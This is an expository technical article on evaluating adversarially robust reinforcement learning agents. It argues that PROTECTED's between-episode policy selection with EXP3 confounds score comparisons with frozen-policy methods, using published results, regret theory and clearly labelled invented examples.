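# Test-time adaptation as a confound when adversarially robust reinforcement learning methods are compared

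## How is a robust reinforcement learning agent normally tested?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, acts, and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, for instance from when a simulated robot starts walking until it falls or time runs out. The return is the total reward of that episode.

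Small errors in the observation can ruin a policy that otherwise performs well. Researchers in adversarially robust reinforcement learning look for training methods whose agents keep earning reward when an attacker tampers with their observations. To rank the methods, they compare the agents' average returns, both with and without an attacker. The agent's policy nearly always stays fixed during this test. One prominent method, PROTECTED, instead keeps adjusting its behaviour from one test episode to the next, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of other methods.

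### The state-adversarial setting

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal setting that the field still uses. At each step, the attacker reads the environment's true state $s$ and shows the agent an altered state $\hat{s}$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state $s$. Similarly, a faulty GPS reading doesn't change where a car is, but a driver who steers by it may hit a wall.

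An attacker with no limits could replace the observation with nonsense, so the setting imposes an attack budget, written $\epsilon$. In most of this literature the budget caps the change to each number in the observation separately:

$$\|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

For simulated robots the cap applies after rescaling, so that a joint angle and a speed count on a similar scale.

Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\nu$ for the attacker, a rule that turns $s$ into $\hat{s}=\nu(s)$. The expected return of the pair is

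$$J(\pi,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $p$ describes how the environment responds to an action. (The theory papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the published score tables list the average reward per episode.) Both scores are values of this one function. The unperturbed score is $J(\pi,\mathrm{id})$, where $\mathrm{id}$ is the attacker that changes nothing; many papers call it the natural reward. The attacked score is $J(\pi,\nu)$ for a named attack at a named budget. Behind every attacked score stands a quantity that researchers would like to know and can rarely compute, the worst case $\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$ over all attackers within the budget. Since any attacker that somebody actually builds does at most as much damage as the worst one, an attacked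 score overstates worst-case performance if it errs at all, sampling noise aside.

Attacks on observations can cause an agent to fail even if it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid world exactly, then let an attacker shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The agent had reached its goal every time before the attack, but now it repeatedly walked into a trap.

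Theory also doesn't provide a perfect agent to measure others against. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that when each policy faces its own worst attacker, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the states responsible for this are very rare in complex tasks. In practice, researchers judge methods by comparing their scores, so the reliability of the comparison depends on the quality of the test.

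### The usual protocol

After training, the researchers freeze the policy's parameters. If the network has a memory, they clear it at the start of each episode. They then run the agent without an attacker for a number of episodes, most often 50, and report the mean return as the unperturbed score.

Next, the researchers attack the trained agent. Some attacks need only the agent's network, which they use to compute each altered observation during the episode. Others must be trained first, so the researchers freeze the agent and run it for many episodes while the attacker learns. For example, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, trained one of their attackers for 500 episodes against each finished agent. The researchers then run the agent under each attack, again for about 50 episodes, and report the mean.

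A learned attacker may be weak only because of badly chosen training settings, so evaluators usually train many attackers and keep the agent's lowest score. Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked each agent with hundreds of attackers of six types and reported the worst result in their summary tables.

The figure after the plus-minus sign in these tables is normally the standard deviation of the returns, not the standard error of their mean. One Hopper agent in the 2021 paper scored 1,076 ± 791 under attack over 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 112. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, and a second agent trained in the same way may score quite differently.

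Recent work keeps to this protocol, with variations. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) trained each agent for 2 million steps, then ran every attack for 50 episodes on each of 20 random seeds. It averaged the middle half of the data and reported the lowest result that any of 2,328 learned attackers achieved. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) limited the overall size of the change to the observation, whereas most papers limit the change to each number in it. It ran 20 episodes per saved copy of the agent and plotted the return over a range of attack budgets, including zero. The formal setting is also unchanged. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still builds its theory on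 the gap between a policy's return without an attacker and its return under the best attacker against that same policy.

### The attacks

Random noise is the mildest test. At each step it adds a uniformly random change within the budget, regardless of what the agent will do. It resembles a poor sensor more than an opponent.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the agent's own network. It computes the direction in which a small change to the observation would most disturb the output, takes a step in that direction, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats, commonly ten times. Researchers borrowed it from work on image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used it in their 2020 experiments on Atari games, where choosing one of a few buttons resembles choosing a label.

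MAD, the maximal action difference attack, searches within the budget for the observation that moves the agent's action distribution furthest from the one it would have at the true state. MAD measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the policies usual in robot control is a scaled squared distance between two average actions. The definition of MAD in the 2020 paper contains no reward or estimate of value, so the most different action it finds need not be the most harmful one. Belaire and colleagues nonetheless describe the attack as reward-based.

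The Robust SARSA attack estimates how actions affect the agent's return. The researchers first run the frozen agent and train a second network, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. An extra term in the training loss keeps this prediction from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because otherwise the gradients of $Q$ would be useless for guiding the attack. The attack then alters each observation so that the agent picks an action with a low predicted return.

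SA-RL, which its inventors called the "optimal" attack (the quotation marks are theirs), trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker sees the true state, outputs a change to the agent's observation, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. It needs to play against the agent many times, but it doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's network.

PA-AD splits the same job into two steps. A learned policy picks the action that would most reduce the agent's long-run reward. PA-AD then uses a gradient step to search, within the budget, for the altered observation that pushes the agent towards that action. The policy has to search only among actions, which is a smaller space than observations because a robot has far fewer motors than sensor readings.

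PGD and MAD disturb the agent's current action without accounting for later effects. SA-RL and PA-AD are learned policies that plan over the whole episode, so they can take a step that looks harmless now but makes the agent fall later. Robust SARSA chooses each change separately, as PGD and MAD do, but evaluates it with a learned forecast of the rest of the episode.

### The tasks and what the attacks do to an ordinary agent

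The relevant tables for PROTECTED cover four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker2d has two legs and walks in a vertical plane, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. In all four tasks, the agent earns most of its reward by moving forward. Zhang and colleagues reported the scores below in 2021 for agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm with no defence against attacks.

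| Task | Numbers in an observation | Budget $\epsilon$ | No attacker | Random noise | MAD | Robust SARSA | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The attacks keep the same order of strength in every row. A score under attack means very little unless the attack is named. For example, the Ant agent keeps 93 per cent of its score under random noise, and somebody who tested it with that alone might call it robust. Under SA-RL, the same agent ends with a negative return because the attacker tricks it into moving backwards.

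An attacked score is also hard to interpret without the attack's budget. Belaire and colleagues give a single budget for each one-step attack, 0.1 for PGD and 0.15 for MAD. The MAD budget is twice the value in the table above for Hopper and three times the value for Walker2d. Their attacked scores can be compared with one another within each column, but not with those of the earlier papers.

The unperturbed score has to be reported with the attacked one because defences often lower performance when there is no attack. SA-PPO, the defence from the 2020 paper, adds to PPO a penalty on how far the policy's output can move within the budget. On HalfCheetah, in the 2021 tests, it scored only 3,632 with no attacker, about half of plain PPO's score, but it still scored 3,028 under SA-RL. Which of the two agents is better depends on how likely an attack is.

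### The methods under comparison

PPO without any defence serves as the baseline, and on the MuJoCo tasks the defended agents are variants of it.

Two of the defences train the agent on attacked episodes. ATLA-PPO alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the current agent and training the agent against that attacker. PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with the PA-AD attacker.

RADIAL and WocaR save computation by not training an opponent. Both compute how much the policy's output could change if the observation changed within the budget. RADIAL then trains the agent on a pessimistic version of the PPO objective, in which good actions get their lowest possible probability and bad ones their highest. WocaR trains an additional network to estimate the worst return that could follow each action, and steers the policy towards actions whose worst return is high.

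RAD minimises a form of regret, the loss from having acted on a false observation. Belaire and colleagues' own methods, A2B and A3B, train the agent to do well without an attacker while narrowing the gap between its return with and without one. Both estimate this gap from the true states that could lie behind the observation. A2B gives a candidate state more weight the more the agent's behaviour there differs from its behaviour at the observation, because an attacker gains by replacing such a state with the observation. A3B compares this replacement with the most disruptive one available from that candidate, and gives less weight to candidates from which the attacker could have done much better. Other groups have not yet satisfactorily confirmed these results. Andam and colleagues left the method out of their 2026 results because it had not converged after 2 million training steps.

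### The fixed policy and the meaning of "confound"

All of these agents are tested with a fixed policy, and the protocol depends on this more than the score tables show. The 2020 paper mentions in passing that the networks are "frozen at test time". Robust SARSA is possible because a fixed policy has a definite $Q$ that researchers can fit. SA-RL relies on a theorem from the 2020 paper, which shows that if the policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment, and finding the most damaging attacker becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The average over 50 episodes also depends on the policy being fixed. Each episode is then a fresh sample of the same $J(\pi,\nu)$, so the order of the episodes does not matter, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering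 it.

Memory within an episode is compatible with this. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their ATLA agents in 2021 with a recurrent network, which takes earlier observations and actions into account, and found that these agents tended to be more robust than the memoryless ones. Such an agent may respond to an attack halfway through an episode. It begins the next one exactly as it began the last, though, and so it still counts as frozen. (Strictly, the theorem about the worst attacker does not cover it, unless the attacker can read the memory too.)

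A confound is a difference between the things being compared, other than the one being studied, that also affects the result. Suppose a researcher takes two identical copies of one trained Hopper agent, attacks the first at a budget of 0.05 and the second at 0.075, and lists them in a table as two training methods. The first will probably score higher, and a reader would credit its training even though the whole difference came from the test.

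The 2020 Atari experiments had a milder problem. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own agents with ten steps of PGD but compared them with published results for an imitation-learning agent that had faced only four. On the game Freeway, the imitation-learning agent scored 32.5 under attack, while one of theirs scored 23.7. They pointed out the mismatch, but nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to training rather than the different number of attack steps.

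An agent that learns from its test episodes introduces this kind of confound even when every agent faces the same attack and budget, because it receives the returns from earlier test episodes and the frozen agents do not. Belaire and colleagues raise this objection against PROTECTED and write that no other approach in the literature adapts at test time. This is true of the methods in their tables but probably too strong as a claim about the whole literature, since the related work section of the 2020 paper already mentions a proposal for a master agent that detects an attacker and switches between several sub-policies.

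## What does it mean for an agent to adapt during testing?

In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced PROTECTED ("pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation") because they found existing defences too cautious. A policy trained for the worst attacker earns less than it could when the attack is weak or absent. They expect weak attacks to be common, since an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and the most damaging attack is hard to learn. Their agent therefore starts testing with several policies and uses the returns it earns during the test to decide which one to rely on.

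### How the policy set is trained

An extra policy is worth having only if no mixture of the existing ones does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose an agent could face attacker X or Y. Policy A earns 6 against X and 1 against Y, while policy B earns 1 against X and 6 against Y. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between A and B averages 3.5 against each attacker. Policy C, which earns 3 against each, is then useless, because the coin toss does better against both. Liu and colleagues call a policy like C dominated. Policy D, which earns 4 against each, is not dominated, because no mixture of A and B averages at least 4 against each.

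D is worth keeping because an attacker may also choose between X and Y at random before each episode. A does better than D against X, and B does better than D against Y, but if the attacker picks each half the time, A and B both average 3.5, while D still earns 4.

In general, a policy set $\tilde\Pi$ dominates a policy $\pi$ outside it if one mixture $\omega$ of its members does at least as well as $\pi$ against every attacker $\nu$:

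$$J(\pi,\nu)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi',\nu)\big]\quad\text{for all }\nu$$

Training adds policies one at a time. Once the set contains $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k$, the next policy is a solution of

$$\pi^{k+1}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega}\ \max_{\nu}\ \Big(J(\pi,\nu)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi',\nu)\big]\Big)$$

where $\omega$ ranges over mixtures of the existing policies. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given candidate and mixture, it finds the attacker against which the candidate has the largest lead. It then takes the mixture that makes this lead as small as possible, and finally the candidate whose remaining lead is the largest. In the example, D has a lead of 0.5 over the best mixture of A and B, and C has a lead of −0.5. Training can stop when no candidate has a lead above some small threshold. For the very first policy there is nothing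 to beat, so the formula simply asks for the highest return against whichever attacker does the least harm.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a simulated robot. Liu and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound, which they get by moving the choice of attacker ahead of the choice of mixture. Their training loop repeats three steps:

1. Find the existing policy that earns the most against the current attacker.
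2. Adjust the attacker with PA-AD so that the new policy's lead over that existing policy grows.
3. Adjust the new policy with PPO so that it earns more against this attacker.

The attacker in this loop searches for attacks under which the new policy would be a useful addition, whereas the attacker in most adversarial training minimises the agent's return.

The main results use five policies. The first trains for 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on each of the other three tasks. Each later policy starts as a copy of the one before it and trains for half as many steps as the first, so the five together need three times as many steps as the first alone. Liu and colleagues put the running time at roughly twice that of PA-ATLA-PPO or WocaR.

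### How the agent chooses a policy during the test

At test time the five networks stay fixed. The agent adjusts only five numbers, the probabilities with which it picks each policy. Researchers call this sort of task a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit": a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. PROTECTED handles it with EXP3. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", as *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) spells it out. (That paper considers EXP3 for a different job, choosing among agents that are still learning, and finds standard bandit algorithms inadequate for it. PROTECTED's policies have already finished training.)

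The agent starts with equal weights, so each of the five policies has a probability of 0.2. In each test episode $t$ it draws one policy $\pi^t$ according to the current weights $\omega^t$, follows it until the episode ends, and observes the total reward $R^t$. It then gives every policy an estimated return for that episode:

$$\hat R^t(\pi)=\begin{cases}R^t/\omega^t(\pi) & \text{if the agent drew }\pi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

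Finally, it computes the new weights from the running totals of these estimates:

$$\omega^{t+1}(\pi)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s\le t}\hat R^s(\pi)\big)}{\sum_{\pi'}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s\le t}\hat R^s(\pi')\big)}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. Dividing by $\omega^t(\pi)$ compensates for the episodes in which the agent used another policy. If the agent draws a policy only one time in ten, each return from that policy counts ten times. Otherwise the policy would look bad merely because the agent rarely tried it. On average the estimate equals the policy's return $R$, since $\omega^t(\pi)\cdot R/\omega^t(\pi)=R$.

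The following invented example has three policies instead of five. Returns are in thousands, and $\eta=0.1$. Under the current attack, policy A always earns 3 and policy B always earns 5.

| Episode | Weights before (A, B, C) | Policy drawn | Return | Estimated return | Weights after (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 3 | 3 / 0.333 = 9.0 | 0.55, 0.22, 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.22, 0.22 | B | 5 | 5 / 0.224 = 22.3 | 0.19, 0.73, 0.08 |
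| 3 | 0.19, 0.73, 0.08 | A | 3 | 3 / 0.193 = 15.6 | 0.53, 0.42, 0.05 |

After episode 1, the exponential is $e^{0.1\times 9.0}=2.46$ for A and $e^0=1$ for each of B and C. The three sum to 4.46, so A's weight is 2.46/4.46, or 0.55.

After episode 3, A has a larger weight than B even though B is the better policy. A would have earned 9 in total over the three episodes and B would have earned 15, but the running estimate is 24.6 for A and 22.3 for B. The estimates are right on average but very noisy early on. C's weight has dropped to 0.05 although the agent has never tried C. These errors take many episodes to average out. Liu and colleagues report that their agent identified the best policy within 800 episodes against the fixed attackers they tried.

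The procedure requires the true return after every episode, which is available in the standard setting because the attacker alters observations but not rewards. The agent doesn't need to know which attacker it faces, or whether there is one.

### Regret, and why the set is finite

Liu and colleagues measure success at test time by regret. Suppose the test lasts $T$ episodes, and in episode $t$ the attacker uses $\nu^t$ while the agent uses $\pi^t$. The regret is the return that the agent missed by not using, in every episode, the single policy that would have done best over the whole series:

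$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\Big)$$

If the best single policy would have averaged a return of 5 over 100 episodes and the agent averaged 4, the agent's regret is 100. The comparison policy stays fixed across episodes, even if the attacker changes. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes $T$ (sublinear regret), because the average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero.

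If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret of the form $\mathrm{poly}(S,A,H)\,T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$ against every sequence of attackers (Proposition 4.3 of the paper). Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode.

The proof uses a tiny task with a good state, a bad state and a dummy state. The agent begins in the good state. The right action keeps it there and the wrong one moves it permanently to the bad state. The only reward comes at the last step, and only if the agent is still in the good state. The attacker always shows it the dummy state. Its observations therefore tell it nothing, and it finds out only at the end whether its whole sequence of $H$ actions was correct. With two actions there are $2^H$ sequences to try, which is already more than a million for an episode of 20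 steps. (The count assumes that the right action can differ from step to step in a way the agent doesn't know. The proof leaves this unstated.)

The proposition motivates the finite set, but it doesn't prove that the robot tasks need one. In this example, the attacker has to replace a state with one that behaves very differently. Liu and colleagues concede that the result may not hold if the attack budget is small and nearby states have similar dynamics and rewards, which arguably describes Hopper or Ant better.

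The remedy is to compare the agent only with the best member of a finite set $\tilde\Pi$. Each member then becomes one option in a bandit problem, and EXP3 comes with a guarantee of sublinear regret. The cost of this weaker standard is the most that an unrestricted policy could gain over the best member of the set:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\tilde\Pi,\Pi)=\max_{\nu}\Big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,\nu)-\max_{\pi'\in\tilde\Pi}J(\pi',\nu)\Big)$$

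The agent's true regret per episode is at most its regret against the set plus this gap. Liu and colleagues prove that some finite set always has a gap of zero, but the set they construct contains every deterministic policy, which is far too many to train. They also describe a task with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of one step's maximum reward. These results don't show whether five policies are enough for a walking robot, so they rely on experiments for that.

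The regret guarantee also differs from an ordinary attacked score, which estimates what one unchanging policy earns in a single episode. The guarantee covers $T$ episodes taken together, during which the agent's behaviour changes.

### Other ways an agent's behaviour can change during a test

EXP3 is one of many ways to change an agent's behaviour after training. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) define test-time adaptation broadly, as any rule that updates the model's parameters, the observations it receives, or both, using only what is available while the model runs. A narrower definition that counts only changes carried from one test episode to the next is more useful for comparing robustness scores. The difference matters because several common techniques alter behaviour during an episode but carry nothing over to the next.

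Recurrent memory is the most familiar way for an agent to adapt during testing. Some ATLA agents use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and so do PROTECTED's policies on Ant and HalfCheetah, but not its policies on Hopper or Walker2d.

In-context reinforcement learning extends this idea by giving a network a growing record of its experience as input. AT-DPT, a method from *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), starts the test with an empty record and adds the latest observation, action and reward after every step. The attacker falsifies rewards rather than observations, and can also adapt to the agent. The agent can learn from reward during the test without any change to its parameters. It counts as adaptive if the tester keeps the record between episodes, and otherwise as frozen.

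An agent can also keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state that could lie behind the current observation. The textbook version updates these probabilities at every step by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\propto P(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the action just taken, $T$ the environment's transition probabilities, and $P(o\mid s')$ the chance that the attacker shows $o$ when the true state is $s'$. The agent rarely knows $T$ or the attacker's behaviour, so A2B and A3B replace this rule with a belief computed from the current observation alone. In their PPO versions, that belief affects only the training signal. At test time the standard A3B agent maps each observation to an action, so it is frozen in the strictest sense. Belaire and colleagues also define versions whose belief is based on the current and previous observations.

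Observation cleaning tries to remove the attack from the policy's input without changing the policy. The idea is well developed for image classifiers. DiffPure, as *TARO* (2026) describes it, adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Too little noise may leave the attack in place, and too much destroys details that the classifier needs. TARO combines estimates made at several noise levels to ease this trade-off. If an agent used such a cleaner with fixed settings, nothing would carry over to the next episode.

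Some methods change the policy's parameters without using rewards. Alfarra and colleagues use the critic, the network that estimated the value of actions during training and that engineers normally discard afterwards. Their baseline, QMAX, stores recent observations and periodically adjusts the policy to favour actions the critic values more highly. Their main method, TEMPO, concentrates on observations where the predicted value is low and adds a term that discourages reliance on overconfident predictions. They tested both on simulated legged robots with extra weight, rough ground or slippery ground, and tried on-device adaptation on a real four-legged robot with a weight on one calf. The paper gives TEMPO's largest gain as 80 per cent in the abstract but 50 per cent in the introduction. None of these conditions involves an attacker. An attacker who alters observations would also alter the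 critic's input, so the gains may not transfer to adversarial tests.

Related work adapts vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *TTT-VLA* (2026) adjusts a learned prompt and leaves the underlying policy in place. It traces this approach to PAD, an earlier method for small manipulation policies. An update can change the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether the update was good, so in *VANE*, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep each candidate update apart from the running policy and adopt it only if later observations support it.

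The method most similar to PROTECTED's test phase was developed for walking robots. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a family of policies that range from bold to cautious. The robot tries each policy once, then always runs the one with the highest upper confidence bound. This bound is the policy's average return so far plus an allowance that is larger for policies with few trials. A real robot settled on the best policy for unfamiliar terrain within two minutes. The rule assumes that each policy's returns come from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for terrain such as gravel, but an attacker can change its behaviour between episodes, and EXP3 was designed for payoffs that change in this way. Liu and colleagues note that an upper-confidence rule could also work for PROTECTED if the attacker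 is unknown but fixed.

The most thorough change is to keep training the policy with rewards from the test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind PROTECTED, do this in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TT-VLA, rewards the robot at each step for progress on its task and refines the policy while the robot works.

| What changes | Feedback used | What reaches the next episode | Example |
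|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | Observations and past actions | Nothing, once the tester clears it | ATLA with an LSTM |
| Belief about the true state | Observations | Nothing, once the tester resets it | A3B with two observations |
| The observation itself | The observation | Nothing | TARO (images only) |
| Policy parameters, without reward | Observations and a critic's predictions | Changed parameters, unless the tester restores them | TEMPO |
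| Probabilities of choosing each policy | The return of each episode | The probabilities | PROTECTED |
| Policy parameters, with reward | Reward at each step | Changed parameters, unless the tester restores them | TT-VLA |

Several entries depend as much on how the tester runs the test as on the method. TEMPO would count as frozen if the tester restored its original parameters before every episode. PROTECTED uses EXP3, which learns only when an episode ends, so resetting its weights before every episode would keep it from learning at all.

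### Why the line is drawn between episodes

Carrying something over between episodes matters mainly because it makes an agent's average return depend on how many episodes the tester runs and which ones are included. If a frozen agent is tested for 50 episodes, all 50 returns measure the same thing. If it has memory, each return includes whatever reward it loses while working out how the attacker behaves. An agent that carries something over is different in episode 40 from what it was in episode 1. For example, an agent that earns 3,000 in each of its first ten episodes and 5,000 in every later one averages 4,000 over 20 episodes, 4,600 over 50, and 5,000 if the tester excludes the first ten as a warm-up.

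Belaire and colleagues add a practical reason. A self-driving car can't rely on learning about an attacker over repeated episodes if the first one ends in a crash. But they don't object to all adaptation, since one of their complaints is that PROTECTED waits until the end of an episode to react when it could react at every step.

The line is still open to dispute, because an agent with memory also responds to its attacker. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent which remembers past observations can detect and exploit patterns in an attack, and so may earn more reward than any memoryless agent. If the objection to PROTECTED is that it learns about its attacker during the test, the same objection applies to a recurrent agent, which does so over a shorter period.

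The length of that period is also partly a matter of convention. A walking robot has no natural point at which an episode ends, and Zeng and Dixit run each policy for a set number of steps. If they treated ten such runs as one episode and reset the selection rule at the end, their robot would count as frozen, even though its behavior during those ten runs would be the same.

Whether an agent carries anything over between episodes is a better dividing line than whether it uses reward, provided that the comparison also reports which agents have memory and which receive rewards. Carry-over determines whether the 50 returns behind a score measure the same agent, which is the more basic problem for score tables. A line based on reward would put TEMPO with the ordinary frozen agents and AT-DPT on the other side, even if the tester emptied AT-DPT's record after each episode. That line has some merit,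 since a true reward signal is valuable information that many deployed systems lack.

### How much does memory within an episode matter?

On Ant and HalfCheetah, PROTECTED has both recurrent memory and EXP3, so its advantage there could come from either. Belaire and colleagues tried to measure memory's contribution by training a version that sees only the current observation. With no attacker, this version scored 2,451 on Hopper, 3,509 on Walker2d and 3,210 on HalfCheetah. The version with observation history but without test-time adaptation scored 3,573, 5,019 and 4,777. Removing the history therefore seems to lower the score by about 30 per cent on each task. Belaire and colleagues conclude that the history is integral to the method and serves as PROTECTED's belief about the attacker.

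The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. Liu and colleagues describe the original Hopper and Walker2d policies as networks without recurrent memory, so removing the history should have changed nothing on those tasks. Belaire and colleagues may have used recurrent networks for all four tasks in their version, or the loss may come from retraining with different settings. They also don't state how many adaptation episodes the memoryless version had. If it had more than one, the fair comparison is with the adapted agent's higher scores, which would make the loss larger than these figures indicate.

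The Ant results are probably a mistake. The paper reports that the memoryless version scored 3,997 ± 285 with no attacker and 2,331 ± 277 under MAD, but the same means and standard deviations appear in another of its tables as HalfCheetah results for PROTECTED with history. That leaves HalfCheetah as the only task on which the comparison plausibly isolates memory, and there the score under MAD fell to 2,241.

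Belaire and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment and gave A3B an LSTM with a history of two observations. Its scores on the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper all changed by less than 2 per cent. On HalfCheetah, they went from 5,538 to 5,641 with no attacker, from 4,986 to 5,002 under MAD and from 5,110 to 5,171 under PGD. On Hopper, in the same three conditions, they went from 3,766 to 3,729, from 3,370 to 3,411 and from 3,465 to 3,453.

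The largest gain came on a simulated motorway, where the unperturbed score rose from 25.8 to 28.8. But the same A3B agent scores 23.8 on that task in the paper's main table, so the baseline is uncertain. Even if the gain is real, achieving it takes a lot of computation, because the belief then has to cover every pair of possible current and previous states.

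## Why does adaptation raise both the unperturbed and the attacked score?

A score table gives each method one row, with a column for each test condition, such as no attacker, random noise or MAD. A frozen agent uses the same policy in every column. PROTECTED can start each column with equal weights on its policies and learn over many episodes which one does best there, so the scores in its row can come from different policies.

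### The best policy in each column

Let the policy set contain $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$, and let $\nu_0,\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m$ be the test conditions, where $\nu_0$ leaves the observations alone. A frozen agent with access to this set can always use one policy, or it can draw a policy before each episode with fixed probabilities $\omega_k$. Its expected score in column $j$ is

$$F_j=\sum_{k}\omega_k\,J(\pi^k,\nu_j)$$

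The adaptive agent's probabilities can differ from column to column. Given enough episodes, it ends up drawing the best policy for that column almost every time, and its score approaches

$$A_j=\max_{k}\,J(\pi^k,\nu_j)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so $F_j\le A_j$ in every column, whatever probabilities the frozen agent uses. The two are equal in column $j$ only if every policy that the frozen agent draws is a best policy for that column. To match the adaptive agent across the whole table, the frozen agent therefore needs a policy that is best in every column. If the set contains one, a frozen agent that uses it loses nothing, and adaptation gains nothing over it. (Adaptation would still beat a frozen agent that draws policies at random, but the researchers could have closed that gap before the test by trying out the policies themselves.)

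PROTECTED's training looks for policies that do well against different attackers, so one policy is unlikely to be best everywhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified diagram that shows each policy as a point, with its return against one attacker on the horizontal axis and its return against another on the vertical axis. The first policy that training finds is the point furthest to the right, the second is the highest point, and the third is the point furthest from the line between those two. A frozen agent can reach any of these points or, by randomising, the points between them. An agent that adapts to each attacker separately gets the first policy's return against the first attacker and the second policy's return against the second, which puts it in a corner beyond all of those points.

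### An invented example

The scores below are invented. The last two rows show an agent's score when it draws the three policies equally often and its score after it has adapted to each condition separately.

| | No attacker | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Policy B | 5,500 | 3,800 |
| Policy C | 4,800 | 4,400 |
| Uniform draw | 5,767 | 3,400 |
| Adapted agent | 7,000 | 4,400 |

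Adaptation adds 1,233 to the uniform draw's unperturbed score and 1,000 to its attacked score without changing any of the three networks. No single policy or fixed mixture of the three reaches both 7,000 unperturbed and 4,400 under attack. A mixture can average 7,000 without an attacker only by always using A, which scores 2,000 under attack.

Robust training usually involves a trade-off between the two scores, and the three policies in the example follow it: the better a policy does without an attacker, the worse it does with one. Adaptation nevertheless raises both scores, and Liu and colleagues likewise present higher unperturbed scores together with greater robustness on their project page. In the example, both scores rise because the agent has time to settle on a different policy in each test. By the end of the test without an attacker, it nearly always uses A, and if an attack then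 began, it would earn about 2,000 per episode until it had relearned. By the end of the attacked test, it nearly always uses C, and it would earn only 4,800 if the attack stopped. The agent still faces the trade-off in every episode, but the table doesn't show this.

The gain also depends on the tester keeping the condition constant within a column. Suppose the tester instead attacks a random half of the episodes and reports one average. A then earns 4,500, B earns 4,650 and C earns 4,600. B, which is never the best choice in the original table, is now the best policy, so the agent can average at most 4,650 by learning from past episodes. With separate columns, its two scores average 5,700. The uniform draw averages 4,583 either way, so mixing the conditions cuts the gain from 1,117 to 67.

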